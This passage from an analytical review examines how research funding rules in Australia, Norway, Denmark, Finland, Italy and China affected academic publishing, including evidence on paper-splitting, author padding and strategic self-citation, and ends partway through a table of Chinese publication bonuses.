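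*Science of science* (2022), a review of the field, notes that other changes were happening at the same time and calls for a convincing "macro-micro-macro link", meaning evidence for each step from the national rule to individual researchers' decisions and back to the national statistics. In Australia, the first step has reasonable support because many universities passed the money down, and the last step is mostly arithmetic. The evidence is weak for the middle step, that researchers wrote more papers or chose easier journals because of what their university paid. National statistics can't show this, however long the series is.

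The dispute also covers a comparison with Norway. Schneider and colleagues found no shift towards low-impact journals under Norway's weighted publication count like the one reported in Australia. Van den Besselaar and Sandström disputed this contrast, and Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch defended it in *Reply to van den Besselaar and Sandström* (2017).

Both sides accept that output rose. The formula probably contributed, given that the rise was confined to universities and sped up around the time the reporting began, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The evidence that quality fell is considerably weaker. It consists mainly of a drop in rank that came too early for the formula to have caused it, and a growing number of papers in journals where, as Butler herself says, good papers also appear.

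### From publication counts to research income

The government had doubts about the formula before Butler's 2003 articles. A ministerial discussion paper of June 1999 said that the publication component had probably raised volume "at the expense of quality", and proposed dropping it. The vice-chancellors' committee, which represented all 36 universities receiving the money, argued for keeping it. More than half of them received over 10 per cent of their research quantum through publications, so many would have lost money. According to Butler, the final policy statement no longer mentioned removing the component. The money tied to publications then tripled. In a review a few years later, most universities still wanted to keep the collection, although Central Queensland University complained that it spent more on collecting and checking its publications than it earned from them.

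The government planned a new assessment of research quality in the mid-2000s but cancelled it, then introduced Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA) in 2010. The publication count stayed in the funding formula until the end of 2016. Neither the count nor ERA is in use in 2026.

The removal of the payments in 2017 allows a second before-and-after comparison, this time with a clear start date. If the payments were keeping output high, growth should have slowed soon afterwards, most of all in the bottom group of journals. If growth continued as before, the likelier explanation becomes the one university representatives had given parliament, which was promotion rules and global rankings. The comparison would be complicated, because ERA continued until 2023 and universities could keep their internal rewards for papers after the government payments ended.

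## Norway, Denmark and Finland: evaluations of weighted indicators

Norway began paying its universities for publications a decade after Australia, under a rule meant to avoid rewarding a surge of weak papers. The Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions developed the indicator in 2003 and 2004, and the government first used it to distribute money in 2006. The association later hired a research centre at Aarhus University in Denmark to find out whether the rule had produced more research, better research or unwanted side effects. *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014), the centre's report, is the fullest evaluation of a weighted publication count in the Nordic countries. The rule was well suited to evaluation because Norway had barely changed it since 2004.

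### A rule built against gaming

A publication earns points only if it appears in an approved journal, series, website or book publisher's list. The national publication committee approves these channels, which are listed in a public register. Sikt, the agency that collects the reports, states in its current instructions, *NVI-rapportering av 2025-publikasjoner* (2025), that a publication must also present new insight in a form that other researchers can check or use. A channel does not qualify if more than two-thirds of its publications come from authors at one institution, so a university can't earn points by founding a journal and filling it with its own staff's work. Editorials and book reviews earn no points, and case reports usually don't either. Institutions may report each publication only once.

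The committee checks the publication channel, but the institution that will receive the points judges whether the paper contains anything new. The rules leave this weakness in place because no national body could read every paper.

Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications* specifies that the cap on the upper level of channels, about a fifth of a field's output, applies to the volume of publications and not to the number of journals. A panel therefore can't get round it by promoting a few very large journals. Every field would otherwise have a reason to move its own journals up, but under the cap a panel that promotes one journal may have to demote another.

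| Type of publication | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 |
| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |
| Book by one or more authors | 5 | 8 |

Publication points determined about 2 per cent of the total funding for universities and university colleges. The government fixed the amount in advance, as in Australia. According to *Publication points and the Norwegian funding model*, a staff guide from the University of South-Eastern Norway, a point was worth 23,726 kroner in the 2018 budget, or roughly 2,900 US dollars at the time. For a whole university this was a weak incentive, as people often say. But Australia's publication count determined an even smaller share of university money in the late 1990s, so low stakes can't explain why Norwegian researchers responded less badly, if they did.

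### Splitting and shared credit

An upper-level article earns 3 points, the same as three lower-level articles. Authors who split an upper-level article into lower-level ones therefore gain points only if they publish at least four, and four earn just one point more. Few projects contain four publishable pieces, and splitting also means giving up the prestige of a leading journal, so the weights probably remove most of the incentive to split articles for researchers who can publish at the upper level.

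The weights do not protect against splitting within a level. A researcher whose work would appear in lower-level journals anyway doubles her points by dividing one article into two. This applies to most papers, since the upper level holds only about a fifth of the output.

Norway used fractional counting to deal with added co-authors. Under the original rule, each institution received the sum of its authors' shares of a paper, so adding a name could not create points. But medical papers often have many authors from several hospitals and universities, while historians tend to write alone. Aagaard and colleagues found that the average humanities professor earned about two and a half times as many points as the average professor of medicine, and they considered the sharing rule the most important cause. Gunnar Sivertsen, one of the indicator's designers, wrote in slides about the problem that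 the indicator lost legitimacy as people inside the universities noticed the imbalance.

The government changed the calculation for publications from 2015 onwards. An institution's points for a publication that it shares with other institutions are now

$$w \times \sqrt{\frac{a}{A}} \times f$$

where $w$ is the weight from the table above, $a$ is the institution's number of author shares and $A$ is the total number. An author share is one combination of an author and an institution, so an author who lists two institutions counts twice. The factor $f$ is 1.3 if a foreign institution is involved and 1 otherwise. If all the authors belong to one institution, it simply receives $w$.

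These are the points that a university earns for a lower-level article under each rule:

| Authors | Original rule | Rule since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the university | 1 | 1 |
| Two from the university, one from another in Norway | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Two from the university, one from abroad | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| One from the university, one from another in Norway | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| One from the university, one from abroad | 0.50 | 0.92 |

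Cristin lists continued protection against padded author lists among the benefits of the change. Adding a colleague from the same university to a paper does not raise the university's total, and adding someone from another Norwegian university to a single paper lowers it. But researchers can raise both universities' totals by adding each other to their papers. Suppose two researchers at different Norwegian universities each write a lower-level article alone. Each university gets 1 point. If each researcher adds the other's name to her own article, each university gets 0.71 points per article, or 1.41 in all. The original rule would have given each university 1 point either way.

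The foreign bonus goes further, because with two or more local authors, adding one foreign name raises the university's points even on a single paper. *Om endringen og bruken av publiseringspoeng* (2016), a memo from the national publication committee (Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget), says a university receives less than 1 point for a lower-level article whenever it shares the article with another institution, but the committee's own formula gives 1.06 in the third row of the table. The main safeguard is therefore a guideline that authors may list an institution only if it made a necessary and substantial contribution. The committee acknowledged that some researchers had read the new formula as a reason to credit more people than they should. Norway accepted some risk of false collaboration because it wanted to encourage collaboration.

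### What happened to output and quality

Aagaard and colleagues analysed publications and citations, surveyed nearly 10,000 researchers and their managers, and studied four institutions through interviews and documents. Total publication points rose by 82 per cent between 2004 and 2012, and the number of Norwegian papers in Web of Science rose by 69 per cent. The number of Web of Science papers was already growing before the indicator was introduced, and Norway was also spending much more on research. They concluded that the extra money explained part of the growth but not all of it, and that the indicator had most likely contributed. They had no comparable group of researchers outside the system, so they based this conclusion on how much growth the extra money could plausibly explain and did not estimate the indicator's effect.

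Most of the increase came from people who had published little before. The number of researchers with at least one publication in a year almost tripled, while research staff grew by about a fifth. Some of the newcomers may have published all along and only begun to register their work once it brought in money. The Web of Science figure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what Norwegians report, but the database was also adding journals in those years.

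Aagaard and colleagues found that, among researchers who published, the yearly number of lower-level publications per person rose by 20 per cent and the number of upper-level ones by 10 per cent, but points per person fell by 9 per cent. Splitting work into more papers at the same level would have raised both publications and points. Papers with more authors would produce the observed pattern, because each author appears on more publications but receives a smaller share of the points for each. Aagaard and colleagues considered growing collaboration the most likely explanation. Adding authors who had done little of the work would produce the same pattern, so the figures are evidence against widespread splitting but not against padded author lists.

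The totals don't quite fit these averages. With nearly three times as many authors averaging 9 per cent fewer points, the total should have risen by 150 per cent or more, not 82. The figures for individuals may include authors at hospitals and research institutes, which joined the common database in 2008, but this is a guess.

Norway's citation impact and the kinds of journals in which Norwegians published stayed about the same while output grew by more than two-thirds. The additional papers were probably cited about as often as the earlier ones, since thousands of rarely cited papers would have lowered the average. However, Norway's impact was already rather low by international standards, and citation data don't cover much of the humanities, where the points mattered most.

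Impact did not improve either. Aagaard and colleagues doubted that the indicator had ever been meant to improve it, because its designers had introduced the two levels mainly to prevent harm. They also noticed a moderate shift away from publishing in Norwegian in the humanities and social sciences, although the number of publications in Norwegian still rose. Aagaard, Bloch and Schneider (2015) later presented the main results in a journal article, *Impacts of performance-based research funding systems*.

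They found that publication kept rising at a fairly steady pace during these years, even though the value of a point fell considerably because the number of points grew. If universities had been publishing mainly for the money, the growth in publications should have slowed.

### Points for people

The indicator's designers warned in 2004 against using it to judge individual researchers, since good work sometimes appears in modest journals and weak work in prestigious ones. Aagaard and colleagues found that universities did so anyway, with some departments monitoring each researcher's points, setting personal targets, publishing comparisons or distributing research resources according to points. Practice varied widely, even between departments in the same faculty, and points mattered most in the humanities and social sciences and in places with little tradition of academic publishing.

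Aagaard (2015), in *How incentives trickle down*, describes universities' internal use of the indicator as a puzzle for organisation theory. The sums were marginal and universities were under little pressure to apply the system internally, so one would expect them not to. Part of the answer may be that the points were easy to use. Heads of department have few simple measures for comparing staff across specialities, and this one had national approval and data already collected. Internal use would also explain why output kept growing as the money per point shrank, since a researcher whose department publishes a ranking has a reason to write another paper whatever a point is worth in kroner.

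About a third of the researchers and 58 per cent of the managers answered the survey. A large share of researchers wanted three levels instead of two, but some wanted a higher level to reward the most prestigious journals, while others wanted a lower one to give credit for textbooks and reports. Many researchers and managers also thought the process for choosing upper-level channels was opaque and sometimes influenced by special interests. Aagaard and colleagues couldn't tell how common such influence was. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because moving a journal up triples the points for everyone who publishes in it, and the people who advise on the move come from the same field.

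The evaluators found no sign of perverse effects in the national publication totals, though they thought individual cases certainly existed. They were more worried about job satisfaction and about younger researchers, who had started their careers with the points already in place. Their surveys and interviews could pick up such concerns, but the surveys covered one period and could not show whether attitudes had changed since 2004.

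In 2016 the national publication committee advised against using points as the deciding factor in hiring, careers or resource allocation. It singled out as dangerous the local practice of giving every co-author the institution's full points for a paper. A paper with five local authors then produces five times the credit inside the university, although the ministry pays for it only once. A department that adopts this practice therefore restores the reward for adding names that the national rule had removed. The committee recommended dividing the points among the contributors.

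### Norway against Australia

The evaluators also asked whether Norway had suffered the damage that Butler reported in Australia. Schneider and colleagues found no drift towards low-impact journals in Norway and credited its weights for the difference.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström objected in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the evidence in Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch's article contradicted its conclusions, which should therefore be considered incorrect. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch defended their reading in a published reply. Other work by van den Besselaar that year concluded that Australia's citation impact had risen under its formula. If that is right, citation impact rose in Australia, which rewarded the number of publications, and stayed level in Norway, which rewarded quality, so the weights had no visible effect on citation impact.

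The case for the Norwegian design depends on a different comparison, with what would have happened under an unweighted count. If an unweighted count would have harmed Norwegian research, then no change is a success. The main evidence that it would have is Butler's Australian figures, which are disputed, so Australia is a poor benchmark for either side.

Even if the Australian figures were undisputed, the two countries would still differ in much besides their weights. Norway's research spending was rising quickly, its rule started ten years later, and Australia's 1988 reforms complicate the comparison. A stronger test would compare fields or departments within Norway. For example, it could check whether journals that moved up a level then attracted more Norwegian papers than similar journals that did not. This would show whether researchers paid attention to the levels, as they must have done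 if the weights protected quality.

Sivertsen and Aagaard (2017) called the effects of such funding systems among the most contested issues in science policy studies, but the disagreement over Norway is narrower. Evaluators and their critics can both accept that output rose and average citation impact hardly changed. They disagree about what would have happened under a different funding rule.

### Denmark and Finland

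Denmark's version of the Norwegian model divided the money into separate pools for the main fields, so a historian's points competed only with those of other humanities scholars. An imbalance in points between fields such as medicine and the humanities then couldn't move money from one to the other. Aagaard and colleagues presented this as an option for Norway, which chose the square root instead. They noted that separate pools give up the single national standard and make research that crosses fields harder to place.

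The indicator applied to all Danish universities at once, so, as in Norway, there is no untreated group to compare them with. Denmark stopped using it around the end of 2021, and the years since could show whether Danish publishing habits depended on the payments. A comparison with Norway, which kept paying for a little longer, would help separate the effect of ending the payments from changes that affected both countries, such as the pandemic.

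Finland's journal classification, the Publication Forum, sorts publication channels into levels 0 to 3, and the education ministry has used the levels to weight publications since 2015. An article earns 0.1 points at level 0, 1 at level 1, 3 at level 2 and 4 at level 3. Publications have determined about 13 or 14 per cent of Finnish universities' core funding, against about 2 per cent of total funds in Norway.

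The difference in points between levels 2 and 3 is too small to discourage splitting. One article at level 3 earns 4 points, but two at level 2 earn 6. Each level has to earn at least twice as many points as the one below to remove the gain from splitting an article in two. The Norwegian researchers who asked for a third level above the existing two would have needed a weight of at least 6 to avoid the same problem, and such a high weight would have made the choice of journals for that level even more contentious.

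Finland is in principle a better place than Norway to look for gaming under a weighted count, because more money depends on the points. If Finnish researchers rarely split their work even with a seventh of core funding at stake, the weights or professional norms must be a substantial deterrent. If they split it often, Norway's clean record may be due more to the small amount of money involved than to the design of its indicator.

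### Why Norway stopped paying universities

In 2026 Norway still does not pay its universities for publication points. Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Orientering om forslag til statsbudsjettet 2026 for universitet og høgskular*, the education ministry's guide to its budget proposal, ties results-based funding to study credits, doctorates and completed degrees.

An expert committee had recommended the change in March 2022, in Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Finansiering av universiteter og høyskoler* (2022). It objected that the ministry used a fixed pot to pay for changes in a university's share of all points, so a university that already published a great deal had to grow as fast as one starting from almost nothing, or lose money. The rule moved funds away from the institutions with the strongest records. The 2014 evaluators had noticed the same movement from large universities to smaller institutions,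 but could not say whether the government had intended it.

The committee also thought the indicator had served its purpose. Publication growth had jumped when Norway introduced it and had since fallen back to roughly the rate of growth in resources. The 2014 evaluation had found no slowing by 2012, but the committee had nearly ten more years of data. It argued that publishing had become part of Norwegian academic culture, especially among new researchers, and would continue without payment. It mentioned splitting as a general risk of paying for output but did not claim that it was common in Norway. Norway therefore abandoned the indicator for reasons other than detected gaming.

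The national publication committee asked the government to keep a small payment, arguing that it motivated universities to report complete and accurate data. The expert committee replied that an incentive must be justified by its effect on what it rewards, and that keeping one for the sake of good statistics had lost sight of its purpose. The ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet) agreed to end the payments. Its slides *Finansieringssystemet for universiteter og høyskoler* (2023) described the research indicators as a marginal part of all research incentives, next to competitive grants from the Norwegian Research Council and the European Union.

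The decision leaves no obvious group to support the journal levels. University researchers sit on most of the panels that maintain them, but their employers no longer gain from the result. Only 9 per cent of the listed panel members came from hospital trusts and 4 per cent from institutes. The expert committee suggested that the government consider weighting by article citations for those sectors, instead of by journal level. That would end arguments over which journals belong at the upper level, but it would also give hospitals and institutes a reason to cite their own work.

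The removal also provides the comparison group that the 2014 evaluation lacked. According to Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Spørsmål og svar om finansieringssystemet for universiteter og høyskoler* (2023), the last payment came in 2024 and depended on publications from 2020 to 2022. Universities have earned no money for work published after 2022, while hospitals and institutes still gain from their points. Institutions had until 9 April 2026 to report their 2025 publications, so the register should now cover three years in which publications earned universities no money.

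If the payments had been keeping output up, university publishing should fall behind that of the hospitals and institutes, especially among staff who began publishing only after the indicator was introduced. The expert committee's view implies that little will change. The comparison will be less clear because many doctors work for both a hospital and a university, the ministry ended its payments for research income at the same time, and researchers had already written many of the 2023 papers when the government announced its plan. Universities may also go on rewarding publications internally, as in Australia.

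## Italy: citation records around career thresholds

Norway's publication points affected individual researchers only where their departments chose to use them. Italian law required researchers to obtain the National Scientific Habilitation, which used such measures, before they could apply for a professorship. Some researchers therefore needed a higher score and others did not, so individuals can be compared in a way that the national figures from Australia and Norway did not allow.

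### The habilitation rule

Law 240 of 2010 reorganised the Italian universities, created the evaluation agency ANVUR and introduced the habilitation. The habilitation criteria became known in 2011, a year before the first round opened.

In the sciences and engineering, ANVUR initially set the thresholds for articles, citations and h-index at the median for permanent staff who already held the rank being sought. A candidate for full professor had to outscore half of the serving full professors on at least two of the three measures. Apart from some exceptions in 2012, the committee could not pass anyone who fell short. In the humanities and social sciences, ANVUR counted research outputs, books, and articles in journals it rated "class A", and did not use citations.

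Two of the three figures for scientists depend on citations, so a candidate could pass without publishing as much as her rivals. In an invented example, the thresholds are 60 articles, 900 citations and an h-index of 16, and she has 45 articles, 880 citations and an h-index of 15. If she writes three new papers that each cite ten of her earlier ones, she reaches 910 citations. If enough of those references go to papers just short of 16 citations, her h-index also rises to 16. She is still 12 articles short, but she passes because she needs to meet only two of the three thresholds.

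ANVUR calculated new thresholds for each round. As long as it based them on the median figures of serving staff, people promoted with inflated citation counts would have raised the threshold for later candidates. Someone who had never padded a reference list could then fall short because of other people's inflated counts.

*The practice of self-citations* (2019) points out that the habilitation did not guarantee a job. According to a newspaper report, Avvenire's *Università, la riforma del reclutamento è legge* (2026), more than 71,000 people have obtained it since 2012 and just under 40,000 have received posts. A commentary in the same newspaper, *Università* (2026), puts the number with posts nearer 31,000. The rest had to keep competing at individual universities, where committees also considered citation figures when ranking applicants, so applicants still had reason to increase their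 citations after passing the threshold.

### Who cited themselves more

Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, examined how self-citation changed in four research areas after the regulation came in. They found a strong and significant increase among those who stood to gain most, namely assistant professors, associate professors and scientists with relatively few citations. This is the pattern we would expect if the regulation's incentives caused the increase.

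Comparing ranks within one country removes several other explanations for a rise in self-citation. Database changes, university budget cuts and the VQR, the evaluation of institutions, affect full professors as well as lower ranks. If self-citation rises mainly below the top rank, the habilitation is the likelier cause.

Full professors are an imperfect comparison group. They had to pass thresholds to sit on a habilitation or hiring committee, so some of them also had a reason to collect citations, which would make the comparison understate the effect. Career stage could bias it in the other direction. An assistant professor with five papers has little of her own work to cite and much more a few years later, so her self-citations would grow faster than a full professor's under any rule. A fair test compares her with people at the same career stage before 2011.

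Seeber and colleagues also found that self-citation increased especially strongly among social scientists, which is odd if their thresholds did not include citations. Psychologists may account for this, because ANVUR assessed psychology by citations, as it did the sciences. If the sample also included social scientists whose thresholds had no citations, their increase needs a different explanation, perhaps local hiring committees.

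Scarpa and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Baccini and colleagues, found an anomalous peak in the self-citation rate of Italian engineers (self-citations divided by all citations) in 2013, the year of the second habilitation round. Growing research teams or narrower specialisms would raise the rate gradually, so a peak at a deadline points to people timing their references. It also suggests that the habit weakened afterwards, as one would expect if people were responding directly to a reward. The peak could still have a cause specific to engineering, and a comparison with engineers in a country without the habilitation would help to exclude this.

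D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, reject the claim that Italian self-citations surged. They used a list published in August 2019 of the 100,000 most highly cited scientists, about 2,000 of them Italian, and found no significant self-citation problem in the Italian group, except perhaps a small deviation near the bottom of the ranking.

But very few of these scientists can have needed more citations to pass a threshold set at the median, so the habilitation was least likely to affect them. Seeber and colleagues found the increase among scientists with few citations, and both findings can therefore be true. D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves say that agencies such as ANVUR should probably exclude self-citations in future because of the "noise" from young researchers, which means they accept much of the argument about careers.

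D'Antuono and Ciavarella also compared the number of scientists from each country on a list for 2017 with the number on a list covering whole careers. Italy had 11.53 per cent more people on the 2017 list, or roughly 230, while every other country had fewer, with a drop of 20 per cent for Japan. They take this as proof that ANVUR had a positive effect. It is evidence that Italy's leading scientists were doing well in 2017, but the career list does not separate the years before and after the policy began, so the improvement may have started long before 2011. A country whose research grew later than Japan's would also do better on the 2017 list.

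### Measuring a whole country

Citation clubs do not show up in counts of author self-citation, because members who cite one another need never have written a paper together. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How performance evaluation metrics corrupt researchers*, an article on the study that the institute funded, explains that strategic citing is hard to document person by person. Baccini and colleagues therefore measured it for the country as a whole. A country self-citation is a citation in which the citing and the cited paper share at least one country. In symbols, inwardness is

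$$I_c = \frac{S_c}{C_c} \times 100$$

where $S_c$ is the number of country self-citations and $C_c$ the total number of citations.

Suppose Italian papers have 200 citations, 50 of them from papers with an Italian author, so inwardness is 25 per cent. If a citation club adds 20 citations among its own members, 70 of 220 citations are domestic and inwardness rises to 31.8 per cent. Inwardness would rise to almost the same figure if Italian authors changed nothing and foreign citations fell from 150 to 107, so a rise in the ratio could come from either.

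Baccini and colleagues compared the G10 countries, of which there are eleven, using articles, reviews and conference papers published between 2000 and 2016 and indexed in Scopus. In 2000 Italy's inwardness was 20.62 per cent, the sixth highest. For papers published in 2016 it was 30.73 per cent, the second highest, with Italy overtaking Britain, Germany and Japan.

Inwardness rose in every country studied, and faster after 2008 than before, so the Italian rules can't account for all of Italy's increase. Part of the shared acceleration may come from when the citations were counted. Baccini and colleagues used citations recorded as of September 2018, when papers from 2016 were less than three years old, and researchers tend to cite their own new papers before others do.

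A country's acceleration is its rise in 2008–2016 minus its rise in 2000–2008. Comparing Italy's acceleration with another country's allows for the shared trend. Italy's was 8.29 − 1.82 = 6.47 percentage points and Germany's was 3.78, a difference of 2.69 points.

| | Rise 2000–08 | Rise 2008–16 | Acceleration | Italy's acceleration minus this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 | 6.47 | |
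| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 | 3.78 | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 | 2.95 | 3.52 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 | 1.11 | 5.36 |
| Average of the ten other countries | 1.18 | 3.55 | 2.37 | 4.10 |

Baccini and colleagues' average rise of 3.98 points for 2008–2016 includes Italy, which makes the Italian rise look less unusual than it was. The last row of the table excludes Italy. Their figures for Sweden and Switzerland are identical to two decimals, possibly because of a copying error, but correcting one would probably not change the average of ten countries much.

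The 4.10-point excess in inwardness amounts to between 5 and 6 of every 100 citations to Italian papers from 2016. About 31 of every 100 were domestic and 69 foreign. If the foreign citations had stayed the same and inwardness had been 4.10 points lower, there would have been about 25 domestic citations alongside those 69. The excess is nearly 4 citations in every 100 with Germany as the comparison and about 7 with France.

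These figures measure the effect of the Italian rules only if Italy's inwardness would otherwise have accelerated as much as the other countries' did, and those countries differ a lot from one another. Germany's inwardness accelerated by 3.78 points although, according to Baccini and colleagues, only Italy regulated academic careers by bibliometric rules in this way. Evidently, something other than a career threshold can raise a country's inwardness by several points in eight years. Italy's acceleration was still well above Germany's.

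As in Australia, the change came slightly early. Italian inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, before ANVUR had evaluated anyone. Baccini and colleagues explain that citations go to earlier papers. A researcher who starts citing herself more in 2012 cites papers from 2009 and 2010, so the change appears in the figures for those years. The habilitation counted citations over the last 10 or 15 years, which gave her a reason to prefer her recent papers, since citations to them would still count in later rounds. This explanation is sound, and more specific than Butler's appeal to early reactions because it follows from how the measure works. It also makes the start of the change harder to date, so anything that happened in Italy between about 2008 and 2012 remains a possible cause.

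### Rival explanations

International collaboration automatically raises inwardness. If Italian and French authors write a paper together and a French team later cites it, Baccini and colleagues count this as a self-citation for both Italy and France, because the two papers share a country. A sudden increase in joint papers could therefore have raised Italy's figure, but they found no unusual increase. Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration among the European countries for most of the period, and ended with the highest inwardness. In nine fields, including chemical engineering and veterinary science, it had the lowest collaboration and the highest inwardness at the same time. Baccini and colleagues measured collaboration as the share of papers with a foreign co-author, which would miss a shift from two-country papers to consortia of thirty countries. One would expect such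 consortia to matter in physics, but Italy's rise in inwardness there was not the largest.

**Field mix.** Italy's figure rose within nearly every field. A shift of Italian research towards subjects in which people mostly cite their compatriots could raise the national figure, but it can't explain these rises within fields. Baccini and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 27 subject fields in Scopus. In 2008–2016 Italy had the largest rise of the eleven countries in 23 of them, all except physics and astronomy, earth and planetary sciences, nursing and the multidisciplinary category.

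Researchers could also have narrowed their topics within each field, which would leave fewer relevant papers to cite and a larger share of them by the same authors. Baccini and colleagues admit that they have no evidence that directly refutes this. They consider it implausible because Italians in almost every subject would have had to turn to nationally studied topics at the same time, while researchers in the other countries did not.

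The spread across fields is also a problem for Baccini and colleagues' explanation, because the 23 fields include the social sciences and the arts and humanities, whose habilitation thresholds contained no citations. If gaming of those thresholds caused the Italian rise, these fields should have stayed closer to the other countries. Scopus covers them poorly in Italy, where scholars often publish books and write in Italian, and Baccini and colleagues advise great caution about the results. The VQR may also have had some influence. Part of the rise may still have come from something that affected Italian academics in general, which could be tested by comparing fields with and without citation thresholds.

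When Scopus adds an Italian journal, it also adds that journal's reference lists, which probably cite many Italian papers, so inwardness rises even if nobody changes how they cite. Comparison with other countries removes this effect only if Scopus added their national journals at a similar rate, which Baccini and colleagues do not test. A test could recalculate inwardness using only citations from a fixed set of journals, although a fixed set has its own bias, as the old dispute over British science showed. Database coverage is a weaker explanation in subjects such as engineering and mathematics, where Italians mostly write for international journals and where the Italian rise was very large.

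Italy cut university funding and restricted hiring after the 2008 financial crisis, around the time inwardness began to accelerate. Researchers with less money for travel may rely more on colleagues nearby and cite them more often. If so, international collaboration should have fallen, but in Italy it stayed low and stable. Cuts could also have strengthened the effect of the thresholds, since each citation is worth more to a candidate when there are fewer posts. The G10 comparison does not include Spain, which went through a similar crisis, so it contains few countries that could show the effect of austerity on inwardness without an Italian-style habilitation.

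If Italian research output grew faster than output elsewhere, inwardness should have risen somewhat without any gaming, because Italian researchers would have had more domestic work to cite. The United States has high inwardness partly because it produces a large share of the world's papers. Better Italian papers are a less convincing cause, because they should attract foreign readers too. It would help to know how many foreign citations the average Italian paper received. In the example above, if domestic citations grew from 50 to 80 and foreign ones from 150 to 165, Italian research would be reaching more people abroad even though inwardness had risen to almost 33 per cent.

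Baccini and colleagues' result does not contradict the claim that Italian research improved, but it does mean that the improvement should be measured without domestic citations. If the excess came entirely from gaming, Italy's citation impact for 2016 papers would be about 6 per cent too high.

None of these alternatives explains the whole Italian pattern well, and the increase in self-citation among junior staff is independent support for Baccini and colleagues' reading. In their published article, they call strategic citing "a most likely explanation". That seems fair for some of the 4-point rise, but it is less clear that strategic citing accounts for all of it.

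### Self-citation, clubs and ordinary use

Inwardness gives the same weight to an author citing her own paper, a member of a citation club citing another member as a favour, and a researcher in Turin citing a paper from Naples because she used its results. In LSE's *Working to the rule* (2019), a summary of their findings for general readers, Baccini and colleagues attribute the surge to author self-citations or citation clubs. They could not say how much each contributed, because the country totals don't contain that information.

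Scopus data can be used to identify and subtract author self-citations. Distinguishing a citation club from ordinary colleagues is much harder and takes network data on who cites whom. *The practice of self-citations* notes that the habilitation rules excluded neither an author's own citations nor those from her network of co-authors. Researchers therefore had a reason to choose clubs over self-citation if they expected a committee to disapprove of self-citation. Clubs are also hard to distinguish from ordinary citation in any country where domestic citation is high, including China, whose size alone would lead its researchers to cite a lot of Chinese work.

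### The habilitation in 2026

Italy has abolished the habilitation. The lower house of parliament gave final approval on 7 July 2026, by 122 votes to 70 with 3 abstentions. Self-citation does not seem to have been the reason. Avvenire's report mentions over 2,000 legal disputes and persistent local favouritism, and a parliamentary document lists wide differences in pass rates between disciplines and between rounds as a problem.

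The new system keeps minimum requirements but drops the national committee. Under *Legge 16 luglio 2026, n. 129* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), candidates will themselves declare that they meet requirements the minister sets by decree, on a proposal from ANVUR. For a professorship, a local committee will then assess 10 to 15 publications and hear the candidate discuss them. The committee will have one internal member and four external members drawn by lot, or three members in total in small disciplines.

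The minister had 90 days from 8 August to issue the decree. On 4 November, Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026) reported in *Reclutamento universitario* that the implementing decrees were late. The old rules apply in the meantime, and people who already hold the habilitation can use it until it expires. But the last application window closed on 10 November 2025, according to the national council of university students (CNSU, 2026). The council warned that researchers on expiring contracts could lose their positions because of the delay.

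The law requires the decree to take account of teaching, funded projects and minimum indicators for the quantity, continuity and distribution over time of a candidate's publications. It does not mention citations. If the decree does not add them, candidates will have less reason to cite themselves and more reason to publish often and at regular intervals, and splitting work into several papers would probably become more useful to them than self-citation. The limit of 15 publications reduces the benefit of splitting, but only after a candidate has met the minimum.

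The students' council nevertheless expects the requirements to reproduce the old bibliometric approach. It wants ANVUR to exclude journal impact factors and calculate any indicators from open citation databases, so that candidates can check the figures. Its suspicion has some basis. ANVUR signed an international agreement to treat metrics only as a complement to expert judgement, yet kept the thresholds decisive in both the habilitation and the VQR, as *ASN e VQR dopo l'adesione italiana a COARA* (2024) pointed out.

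Ciavarella, who defended the effects of evaluation in 2019, now writes with Cacucciolo about the distorting effects of numerical thresholds. They think the reform goes in the right direction but remains mainly bibliometric, and they would like universities to choose candidates based on a few papers that independent experts have read. They also want the quality of a university's hiring to have a guaranteed minimum weight in its merit-based funding. The law already requires ANVUR to evaluate each new professor three years after appointment, with the results affecting the university's budget. If ANVUR relies on citation counts for this, professors will still have an incentive to cite their own work after they are hired, and their universities will share that incentive.

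## China: university bonus rules and journal submissions

Chinese universities paid cash for papers, whereas citations helped Italian scientists only by getting them past a threshold they had to meet before applying for a post. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 documents from 100 universities that set out the payments between 1999 and 2016.

Around 1990 the physics department at Nanjing University began paying 25 US dollars for each paper in a journal listed in the Science Citation Index (SCI). By the mid-1990s it paid between 60 and 120 dollars. Nanjing had more indexed papers than any other Chinese university for seven years running, and other universities copied its rules. They also wanted indexed papers because these counted towards their rankings and funding applications.

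### The price list

Universities set out their bonuses in internal documents, which some kept confidential so that competitors could not match the bonuses. Quan and colleagues found most of the documents on university websites through the search engine Baidu, and university staff supplied others privately, so the sample was not random. They obtained rules from 58 of the 112 universities in the state's two elite programmes but only 42 of the 1,124 ordinary ones, and those 42 published about twice as many international papers as the average ordinary university. The study covers natural science, engineering and medicine.

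The bonuses ranged from 30 to 165,000 dollars for a single paper. In 31 of the 168 documents, the university paid the same sum for every indexed paper. In 49, the sum rose with the journal's impact factor, sometimes as a simple multiple of it. The most common method, used in 99 documents, sorted the journals in each field into four bands drawn up by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The first band held the top 5 per cent of journals, the second the next 15 per cent, the third the next 30 per cent and the fourth the bottom half. Only 15 documents offered money for citations a paper later received. These numbers add up to more than 168 because some universities combined methods.

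Quan and colleagues compared the rules by calculating what each would have paid for a paper in each of nine well-known journals. The averages below come from 40 universities whose rules went back to 2008 or earlier.

| Journal | 2008 (US$) | 2012 (US$) | 2016 (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | 26,212 | 33,990 | 43,783 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 3,156 | 3,664 | 3,513 |
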